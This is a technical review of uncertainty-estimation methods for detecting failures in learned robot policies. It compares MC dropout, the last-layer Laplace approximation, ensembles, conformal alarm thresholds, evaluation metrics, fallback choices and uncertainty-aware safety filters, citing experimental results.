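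Klein found a similar shortfall on images. The test used Dirty-MNIST, a collection of clean and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached an AUROC of 0.99 and variational inference 0.75, although the two were about equally accurate. The variational network counted much of its uncertainty about clothing as aleatoric. Switching to the better LeNet-5 architecture raised the variational AUROC to 0.93, recovering most of the loss. On the crescents, the variational AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.87 depending on the activation function, while accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%, so a team that tuned such a network for accuracy would learn almost nothing about its value as a monitor.

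### MC dropout

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. At every training step, it sets each unit's output to zero with probability *p* and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. Engineers normally switch it off after training. MC dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network several times, with a different random set of units zeroed each time.

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) gave dropout a Bayesian interpretation. As Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, dropping a random set of units amounts to drawing weights from a distribution, and training with dropout reduces the KL divergence between that distribution and the posterior. Dropout training is therefore a form of variational inference in which a unit's outgoing weights are either all zero or equal to their trained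 values scaled up.

The attraction is convenience. Training does not change, the robot stores one ordinary set of weights, and a network that already contains dropout layers needs no new training at all. Each draw still costs a forward pass. For outputs with several components, the epistemic estimate is the covariance across passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses it for the predicted positions of cars:

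$$\Sigma_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mathbf p_t^{(m)}-\bar{\mathbf p}_t\big)\big(\mathbf p_t^{(m)}-\bar{\mathbf p}_t\big)^{\top}$$

Here **p** is the position predicted for time *t* in pass *m*, and the bar marks the average over all passes. The result describes an ellipse of uncertainty around the car at each future time.

The size of the spread depends heavily on the designer's settings. Suppose dropout acts just before a final layer that adds up contributions *c*ᵢ from its units. The variance across passes is then

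$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

If two units each contribute 1 metre to a predicted distance of 2 metres, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives a variance of 2 square metres, and a rate of 0.1 gives 0.22. If a hundred units contribute 2 centimetres each, the prediction is still 2 metres, but the variance at a rate of 0.5 falls to 0.04. The variance formula does not include the number of training examples, so more data can change the variance only through the learned weights.

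Concrete dropout, one of the two methods that Feng and colleagues tested for robot vision, learns the dropout rates from the data together with the weights. The rates no longer need manual tuning, but the designer must still choose which layers to apply dropout to. That choice can matter more than the rate. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that applying dropout only in the network's output head made MC dropout look materially worse at detecting errors, while changing the rate, which was tested on only one dataset, had smaller effects.

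Klein reports a failure of MC dropout that matters for robots. Networks learned a noisy sine curve from data with several gaps, where a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should rise. With most activation functions, the MC dropout estimate did not rise in the gaps, and in the best case it had a single peak in the central region. Ensembles of about ten networks worked reliably with several activation functions.

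### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Training has found a peak of the posterior, *w*\*. Around the peak, the logarithm of the posterior looks like an upside-down bowl, and Feng and colleagues write it as a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$\ln p(w\mid D)\approx\ln p(w^*\mid D)-\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)$$

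*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, which measures how sharply that function curves in each direction. Taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean *w*\* and covariance *H*⁻¹. The variance is small in directions of high curvature, where the data constrain the weights tightly, and large in flat directions, where the weights could change a lot without hurting the fit.

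For a network with 10 million weights, *H* has 10¹⁴ entries. Feng and colleagues shrink it by treating the layers as independent and representing each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, these matrices have about half a million entries in total, instead of 69 billion.

The last-layer version goes further and keeps every weight fixed except those in the final layer. All the earlier layers then act as a fixed function that turns an input *x* into a list of features φ(*x*), and the output is a weighted sum of those features. For a single output with Gaussian noise, the posterior covariance and the epistemic variance of a prediction are

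$$\Sigma=\Big(\lambda I+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi(x_n)\,\phi(x_n)^{\top}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

where λ is the prior precision (one divided by the prior variance of each weight), σ² is the noise variance and *N* is the number of training inputs. In this case the bowl is exactly quadratic, so the only approximation is the decision to ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers. For classification the Gaussian is also approximate.

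Take a network with two features, a prior precision of 1 and a noise variance of 1. If 100 training inputs all have the features (1, 0), the matrix in brackets and its inverse are

$$\begin{pmatrix}101&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.0099&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A new input with features (1, 0) gets a variance of about 0.01. An input with features (0, 1) gets a variance of 1, the same as under the prior, because no training example used the second weight. Another 900 examples at (1, 0) would cut the first variance to 0.001 and leave the second at 1, as should happen with an epistemic estimate.

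Neither formula uses the training outputs, so the variance at (1, 0) would still be 0.01 even if the network's predictions there were badly wrong. The score measures how well the training inputs cover a direction in feature space and does not detect bias in the predictions.

Klein reports tests on Dirty-MNIST in which the last-layer Laplace approximation came close to an ensemble of five networks at distinguishing clothing from digits. The figures below are AUROC values for this task.

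| Method | Clean digits against clothing | Ambiguous digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 97.7% | 76.1% |
| One network with last-layer Laplace | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 99.0% | 93.9% |

The gain over an ordinary network is small for clean digits and large for ambiguous ones, where a separate epistemic score is useful. The ensemble also classified more digits correctly, 83.3% against 80.7%, because averaging several networks improves the prediction. The last-layer Gaussian does not change the features, and most of the errors remain.

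### Feature collapse

The last-layer calculation uses the input *x* only through its features φ(*x*). Suppose the robot with the two-feature network meets an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a low glass table, and the earlier layers turn its image into the features (1, 0). The formula then gives a variance of about 0.01, the same as for the 100 familiar inputs. The table may look nothing like those inputs, but the earlier layers have removed the difference.

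This is called feature collapse, and it happens because the training loss depends only on the output. If every route in the training data was clear, the correct steering may have depended only on where the walls were, and the network could reach a low loss while discarding everything else. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li et al., 2026) describes the same risk in robot policies, whose final layers may retain only the information needed to predict a movement.

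Changing the prior or collecting more examples of clear routes does not help. One remedy is to give the last layer extra features that preserve the difference, and to set their output weights to zero so that the robot's actions stay the same. In the example, if a third feature is 0 for all the training inputs and 1 for the glass table, the table's features become (1, 0, 1) and its variance rises from 0.01 to 1.01. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues take such features from observation embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the robot's inputs that the policy already computes. This works only if the table's embedding differs from those of the training inputs.

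Feature collapse also affects sampling methods. If dropout acts only after the layer where two inputs' features become identical, their predictions have the same spread, which is one reason to place dropout earlier. In an ensemble, each member learns its own features, so one network may merge the table with the open floor while another keeps them distinct. All the members can still discard the same detail if it never affected the training loss.

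### Storage and forward passes

Consider a network with 10 million weights, 512 features in the final layer and one output.

| Method | Training | Numbers stored | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Five separate runs | 50 million | Five forward passes |
| Gaussian variational inference | One run with random weights, plus tuning | 20 million | One forward pass per draw, about 30 |
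| MC dropout | One ordinary run with dropout | 10 million | One forward pass per draw, often 10 or more |
| Last-layer Laplace | One ordinary run, then a pass over the data for the curvature | 10.3 million | One forward pass and a small matrix product |

MC dropout takes less memory and training time than an ensemble, but it can easily need more computation while the robot is moving. The last-layer Laplace approximation needs by far the least computation to run, but it describes the posterior only around one solution. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with variational inference, which fits its Gaussian directly to the posterior instead of setting its width from the curvature at one point.

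### Ensembles against MC dropout

For several years the main practical choice was between ensembles and MC dropout. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) ran an influential comparison on two driving tasks. They trained every network on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones, to imitate the unfamiliar conditions a vehicle meets.

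One task was depth completion, which fills in a full depth map from a camera image and scattered laser measurements. The networks were trained on 18,930 synthetic examples and tested on 1,000 real ones. The other task was to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pavement and so on, with 2,975 synthetic training images and 500 real test images. For depth completion, 33 networks were trained to form ensembles of up to 32 members, and 16 were trained with dropout. For street scenes, 26 networks were trained for ensembles of up to 16 members, and 8 with dropout. Both tasks used a dropout rate of 0.5 in several of the middle or late layers.

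Gustafsson and colleagues tested whether the most uncertain pixels also had the largest errors, and whether the predicted uncertainty matched the size of the errors. On depth completion, ensembles ranked pixels by error better than MC dropout at every ensemble size. Ensemble calibration also improved as members were added, while MC dropout's calibration got steadily worse with more passes. On street scenes, both methods improved with more samples, but ensembles generally improved faster, and MC dropout remained somewhat overconfident. Gustafsson and colleagues concluded that ensembles should be the new default.

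They also compared ensembles and MC dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on two small artificial problems. The ensembles' predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, even though MC dropout has the more explicit Bayesian derivation. Their explanation is that a neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, and ensemble members that start from different points tend to end up at different peaks.

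The experiment's scores measured total uncertainty, so they do not show how well epistemic uncertainty alone detects failures. The driving tasks also used only one dropout rate and placement each, and Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks.

A newer comparison gives a closer result. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained networks to label driving scenes from the MUAD dataset. They used 3,420 images for training and a separate set of 1,668 to test how well the networks detected unfamiliar content, and averaged the results over three runs.

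| Measure | One network | MC dropout, 10 passes | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling quality (mean overlap with the true regions) | 71.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Errors among the 80% most confident predictions | 1.20% | 1.72% | 0.93% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar content | 81.3% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| False alarms when catching 95% of unfamiliar content | 57.2% | 49.3% | 51.4% |

The ensemble was clearly better than MC dropout at labelling and at keeping errors out of its confident predictions, which agrees with the 2019 findings. MC dropout did worse than a single ordinary network on both. The ensemble and MC dropout detected unfamiliar content nearly equally well, with MC dropout raising slightly fewer false alarms.

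MC dropout can also outperform deep ensembles. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of devices that decode imagined movements from brain signals, MC dropout detected unfamiliar inputs better than every other method tested, including deep ensembles, and the difference was statistically significant. Brain signals are very different from camera images, but the result is a reason to test both methods on the robot's own data.

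The false alarms are a more immediate problem than the ranking. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar content in the driving scenes, either method would also flag about half of the familiar content.

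## From an uncertainty score to a stop or a request for help

A monitor turns an uncertainty score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. Because examples of failure are hard to collect, engineers usually set the threshold from successful runs alone. This lets them control the rate of false alarms, but not the rate of missed failures.

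### A threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a limit from past scores without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, apply it to a surgical robot in four steps:

1. Collect *N* successful runs of the policy.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
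3. Sort these *N* peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate α and use the peak in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

With 19 runs and α = 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its peak exceeds this threshold. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, each has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm at any point during the run. Scores within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the calculation uses only one number per run.

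A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration runs. With ten runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. But *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* used a 95% quantile after calibrating a real chair-pushing robot on ten runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the small-sample correction in step 4, and treats the resulting false-alarm rate as approximate.

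The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. If the 19 runs happen to have low peaks, the threshold will be too low. The chance that the robot's actual false-alarm rate is above 10% is 14% with 19 calibration runs and 2.5% with 99.

### A threshold that changes during the task

Uncertainty often rises and falls during a normal run. Suppose a robot arm's score averages 0.2 while it moves through free space and 0.6 while it inserts a peg. A constant threshold has to be above 0.6 to avoid false alarms during insertion, so a score of 0.5 in free space would raise no alarm, although it is far above normal for that part of the run.

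Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues instead use a band that follows the normal course of the score:

1. Split the successful runs into two groups.
2. At each time step *t*, average the scores of the runs in one group. Call this average μₜ.
3. For each run *j* in the other group, find the largest amount by which its score *s* exceeds the average at any step.
4. Take the (1 − α) quantile of these largest deviations as the width *w*, and add it to the average.

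$$d_j=\max_t\,(s_{j,t}-\mu_t),\qquad \eta_t=\mu_t+w$$

If *w* is 0.15 in the example, the threshold ηₜ is 0.35 in free space and 0.75 during insertion. Xu and colleagues also use a version that widens the band at steps where successful runs vary more. Each run again contributes one number, its largest deviation, so the band limits the chance of any false alarm during a whole successful run. Wang and colleagues first cut their navigation recordings into segments of equal length, so their limit applies to each segment, and a long route has many chances of a false alarm.

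A simpler method sets a separate threshold at each time step, using a quantile of the scores at that step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the two conformal thresholds on three simulated and two real manipulation tasks. The paper's monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also highly uncertain. Detection time is the fraction of the maximum run length that passes before the alarm.

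| Threshold | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the peak of each run | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The separate quantiles caught the most failures and caught them earliest, but they don't guarantee a false alarm rate for a whole run, because every step adds a chance of a false alarm. The conformal thresholds also produced false alarm rates above their targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The test runs included unfamiliar conditions, which the conformal guarantee does not cover, and the team reused the monitor's training runs for calibration.

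### What the guarantee leaves out

The calibration uses no failed runs, so it cannot limit the number of missed failures. A monitor with random scores would satisfy the guarantee by raising an alarm on 5% of the successful runs, but it would detect only about 5% of the failed ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones.

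The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs being exchangeable with the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues calibrated bands on a robot that folded a flat towel, then tested them with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula on the table. On this and a similar cleaning task, most of the tested methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. They suggest that successful runs in the new conditions were slower and jerkier, which raised their scores. Calibrating on successes from the new setting helped, but the robot must first succeed there. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes the same difficulty with tasks unseen at calibration time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges that hardware wear and sensor drift can change the data even in one place.

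### Measuring a detector

For failure detection, the AUROC is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. It measures how well the scores rank runs across all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the chosen threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports it for whole runs and individual moments. The difference matters when a robot misses an object, tries again and succeeds, because a high score during the miss is reasonable even though the run counts as a success.

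Balanced accuracy measures the decisions at one threshold. It is the average of the true positive rate (TPR), the share of failed runs with an alarm, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of successful runs without one:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR})$$

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. One of Xu and colleagues' policies moved a can successfully in 98% of familiar runs, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have 98% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

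Neither measure rewards an early warning. Römer, Kobras and colleagues therefore introduced timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for a failure the later the detector catches it. If *tᵢ* is the time of the alarm in failed run *i* and *T* is the maximum run length, then

$$\text{timestep-wise accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{failed}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\Big(1-\frac{t_i}{T}\Big)+\text{TNR}\right)$$

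A detector that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Its timestep-wise accuracy is 0.65 if its correct alarms come halfway through the run on average, and 0.81 if they come a tenth of the way through. A detector that flags every run at the start has a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.5, as does one that catches every failure with no false alarms but only at the last moment.

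Very early alarms deserve some suspicion, because an alarm raised before a failure begins may be a real prediction or a false alarm in a run that later failed for another reason. Both raise timestep-wise accuracy. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor warned sooner than another on two groups of tasks, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7% to 21% for the slower monitor.

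### How false alarms add up, and what smoothing costs

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for a single check can make a robot unusable. At 10 checks a second, a rate of 1% per check causes one false stop every ten seconds on average, if the checks are independent. The chance of a minute without a false stop is 0.2%. To keep the chance of a false stop during a 30-second task at 5%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.017%.

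Consecutive camera images are nearly the same, so real checks are not independent and false alarms tend to come in bursts. If each burst lasts two seconds, the same 1% rate gives one false stop every 200 seconds.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose it fails in 2% of runs, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs there will be 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A person who responds to these alarms will find nothing wrong most of the time, and may start to ignore them.

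Averaging the score over recent steps smooths out brief spikes but delays the alarm. Suppose the normal score is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and the monitor averages the last ten checks. A single reading of 1.0 raises the average only to 0.28. If the score jumps to 1.0 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the sixth check, which is five checks, or half a second, later than without smoothing. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres in that time.

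Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that a detector using only the current step flagged most successful runs, while a sliding window greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up all the scores since the start of the run also improved accuracy but greatly delayed detection, and it seemed to detect failed runs mainly because they lasted longer. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* uses a window of 50 samples that gives the most weight to recent ones, which shortens the delay.

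Huang and colleagues measured the delay on simulated and real surgical tasks. Their monitor scores how unlikely the latest wrist-camera image is, given the preceding images and the robot's commands. It caught 95.6% of failures, raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs, and gave its warning an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. When they trained it four times from different random starts, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms on an average of 4.7% of successful runs.

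### Whether the score or the threshold matters more

Ensembles and MC dropout are worth their extra computation only if they change what the robot does. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) tested this with networks that recognise human activities from recorded sequences. A robot acts on the network's prediction if the uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise defers to a fallback.

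The network correctly classified 63.5% of test examples in EGO4D (7 classes of first-person activity), 96.5% in iAssist (8 classes recorded with wearable sensors) and 46% in GTEA (20 classes). The comparison covered seven uncertainty scores. Four are simple functions of one network's softmax probabilities: entropy, margin, variation ratio and least confidence. Two come from 30 passes of MC dropout, and one is the entropy of the averaged prediction from three networks.

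The table shows the EGO4D results. The correlation is between the rank of the uncertainty score and whether the prediction was wrong. A perfect ordering would give about 0.83 here, not 1, because a prediction can only be right or wrong.

| Score | Forward passes | Correlation with error | AUROC for errors | Same decision as softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 | 0.288 | 0.666 | – |
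| Other three softmax scores | 1 | 0.287–0.288 | 0.666 | 97.8–97.9% |
| MC dropout, entropy | 30 | 0.264 | 0.647 | 98.1% |
| MC dropout, epistemic variance | 30 | 0.283 | 0.660 | 99.2% |
| Ensemble of three, entropy | 3 | 0.300 | 0.673 | 99.5% |

When each threshold was set so that the robot acted on the same share of inputs, the scores led to almost the same decisions, and the 30 passes of MC dropout gave no benefit.

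Moving the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the score. Acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions reduced the robot's error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while replacing softmax entropy with the margin changed the accuracy of its actions by less than half a percentage point. In a simple simulation where wrong predictions could cause collisions, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the threshold let the robot act more often. When the robot acted on its own 40% of the time, the four scores tested gave very similar collision rates.

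This comparison is somewhat uneven, because the lower error rate comes at the price of deferring 90% of the time. A better score could reduce errors without more deferrals. Gaus and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by its expected cost:

$$J=C_{\text{error}}\times(\text{share acted on})\times(\text{error rate when acting})+C_{\text{defer}}\times(\text{share deferred})$$

On EGO4D, always acting gives a loss of 0.365 *C*_error. Acting only on the most confident tenth and deferring the rest gives 0.020 *C*_error + 0.9 *C*_defer, which is lower only if *C*_error is more than about 2.6 times *C*_defer.

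Gaus and colleagues trained the network on smaller parts of the data and found that uncertainty scores ranked errors reliably only when accuracy was above about 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist. When they removed half the frames from the test sequences, the scores still ranked errors reliably on all three datasets, but deferring did not reduce the error rate on GTEA. On EGO4D, they report that the error rate fell from 38.8% to 11.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% for the most confident tenth of the data with no frames removed.

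When a random fifth of the classes was left out of training, higher uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the unseen activities. The AUROC was 0.35 on EGO4D, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.49 on iAssist, where guessing gives 0.5. The EGO4D network gave unseen activities a higher average top probability than familiar ones (73.8% against 66.3%), probably because the unseen activities looked like known ones. When the rarest classes were left out instead, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 0.67.

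These results are a good reason to try softmax entropy before using an ensemble, at least for ranking errors on familiar kinds of input. They are weaker evidence against using disagreement between ensemble members to detect unfamiliar input. The ensemble had only three members, and its score was total entropy, not the disagreement between them. Gaus and colleagues attribute the poor detection of unseen classes to softmax-based scores. The data came from activity recognition, and the simulation assigned activities to left, straight or right by an arbitrary rule, so neither closely resembles a robot controlling its own movements.

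### Unfamiliar scenes and failing robots

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise false alarms about failure, because a policy may succeed in a new scene. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a pair of simulated robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of attempts. Detectors that compared camera images with those from the calibration runs raised an alarm on every one of these successes. A detector that checked whether the policy's successive plans agreed let 93% of the successes finish and caught 99% of the failures. Römer and colleagues (2026) also warn that a change in the input is not a reliable sign of failure for today's large multi-task policies.

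Policies also fail in familiar scenes. One of Xu and colleagues' policies failed in 23% of runs at a difficult assembly task under the conditions it was trained for. Such a policy chooses its actions partly at random, and an unlucky choice can cause a failure even when the training data cover the scene well. Epistemic uncertainty may stay low in such cases. The detector that checks for consistent plans caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robot mostly followed a consistent but wrong plan, such as putting an object in the wrong place.

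FIPER therefore requires two signs of trouble before raising an alarm. With a separate quantile at each step, accepting either sign caught every failure but interrupted 95% of the successful runs, compared with 35% when both were required. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest accepting either sign, with a stricter threshold, when a failure could hurt someone.

### Choosing a fallback

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it works for a slow wheeled robot or an arm over a table. It is dangerous for a car in fast traffic, and a legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall. Asking a person for help handles the widest range of problems, but someone has to be available, and the robot needs a safe way to wait. Backing up along a known path, as Wang and colleagues' robot does, doesn't require a person, but the path must still be clear.

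Gaus and colleagues found that changing the fallback from waiting to driving straight on substantially increased costs and collisions in their simulation, even though the ranking of the uncertainty scores hardly changed. Their cost formula assumes a fixed cost for every deferral, so a team whose fallback can itself fail should include that risk in *C*_defer.

### Steering away before the robot reaches the unknown

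All of these fallbacks start after the score crosses the threshold, which may be too late for a moving robot to avoid failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a system that uses epistemic uncertainty to plan ahead. It relies on a world model, which is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state *z*, and predicts how each action will change *z*.

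A latent safety filter uses these predictions to judge whether the robot can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(*z*) be a learned safety margin that is negative in failure states such as a collapsed tower. The safety value of a state is

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where *z*′ is the predicted state after action *a*. This is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that, according to the model, failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the filter checks the value of the predicted next state. If it is too low, the safest available action replaces the planned one.

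The prediction can be badly wrong in situations missing from the training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into an area the model had never seen, and the model predicted that it would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. UNISafe therefore trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement as another kind of failure:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

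Here *u* is the disagreement, ε is a threshold from conformal prediction and κ is a positive constant. The margin becomes negative when *u* exceeds ε. If a car needs one metre to turn away from an unfamiliar area, its safety value is negative when it is heading straight for the area and is less than one metre away. The filter has to turn the car before it gets that close, although the ensemble's predictions for the next step may still agree.

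Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Known failures and variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
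| Known failures and UNISafe's disagreement measure | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The choice of uncertainty score mattered much more here than in Gaus and colleagues' tests. UNISafe uses the formula for mutual information, but with a form of entropy that is easy to compute for Gaussians. Under this measure, two members whose means differ slightly count as agreeing if both predict a lot of noise. The plain variance ignores the predicted noise, which may be why it made the robot too cautious to finish. The threshold also mattered. In a driving simulation, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher. When a real arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures only.

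Seo and colleagues' conformal guarantee covers only how often the filter misclassifies familiar transitions as unfamiliar, not whether the robot will avoid failure. The filter also depends on what information the latent state preserves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe situation can share one latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them the same way.

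Disagreement can also stay low when the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's members still agreed with each other there, and the car crashed with UNISafe in control. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the state the robot then observes. When the errors grow, their filter considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the worst of them. In simulated and hardware experiments, it had significantly fewer failures than earlier latent filters. However, the filter can react to the slippery patch only after the car has started to slide, whereas disagreement, when it works, gives a warning before the car reaches the patch.

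## Navigation experiments with ensembles and Bayesian networks

In most experiments with mobile robots, a planner compares many possible movements and penalises those for which the models' predictions differ, so the robot slows down or turns away early. Few experiments have used this disagreement as a simple alarm. Most of the gains come from simulators or recorded data, though experiments published in 2017, 2018 and 2025 used the uncertainty estimates to steer real vehicles.

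### Slowing down where the models disagree

A robot that learns to avoid collisions by trial and error has to hit something first. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to make sure that it does so slowly. Their network takes a small greyscale camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs a score *f*. The logistic function *L* turns this score into a collision probability. They trained several copies on bootstrapped data, ran each copy with dropout switched on, and used the spread of the scores to raise the probability:

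$$\tilde P=L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\Big),\qquad \text{cost}=\text{task cost}+c\,\tilde P\,v^2$$

Here *v* is the speed, and λ and *c* are constants that the designer chooses. If the average score is −3, the collision probability is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 2 and λ = 1, the probability rises to 27%. Halving the speed cuts the collision cost to a quarter, so the robot chooses slow movements where the networks' predictions differ and fast ones where they all predict a clear path.

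The spread has to be calculated from the scores before the logistic function is applied, because the function flattens out near 0 and 1. Scores of −8 and −4 are far apart, but they become probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%, which look like agreement.

In simulation, 50 networks guided a quadrotor past a single cylinder at a target speed of 0.5 metres per second. A planner that ignored uncertainty came close to that speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Penalising disagreement between the networks reduced the speed of the crashes, but a very large penalty also slowed learning.

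Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread with a constant to test whether any extra caution would have helped. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor no safer, and 100 made it safer but much worse at its task. The spread must therefore have carried some information about the surroundings.

The experiments on real vehicles used only five networks because the robot had to decide in real time. A Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor learned to fly around one obstacle at up to 1.6 metres per second. A human pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a crash. The quadrotor had substantially fewer crashes than a version that ignored uncertainty, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach the target speed. A one-tenth-scale car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the comparison car and drove about as fast.

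Each car experiment was run only twice, so the 13% figure is weak evidence. After training, the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs with either planner. Its training was gentler, but its final behaviour did not clearly improve.

### Pedestrians and faulty observations

Slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method to moving pedestrians and removed the link between uncertainty and speed. Their simulated vehicle compares 11 possible headings and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

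$$\text{cost}=200\,\mathrm{Var}[P]+25\,\mathbb{E}[P]+2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

*P* is the predicted collision probability and *t* is the estimated time to the goal. Five recurrent networks each process a sequence of past observations 20 times with dropout, so the mean and variance come from 100 predictions. With these weights, a variance of 0.05 carries the same penalty as a collision probability of 40%.

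During training, the simulated pedestrian cooperated by moving out of the way. Lütjens and colleagues then tampered with the vehicle's observations and compared the vehicle with one whose planner had no variance penalty. The table gives the variance summed over the 11 headings.

| Observations of the pedestrian | Total variance | Collisions, compared with no variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | About the same |
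| Noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% missing at random | 1.93 | About the same |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the total cannot exceed 2.75. With the position hidden, the predictions disagreed about as much as possible.

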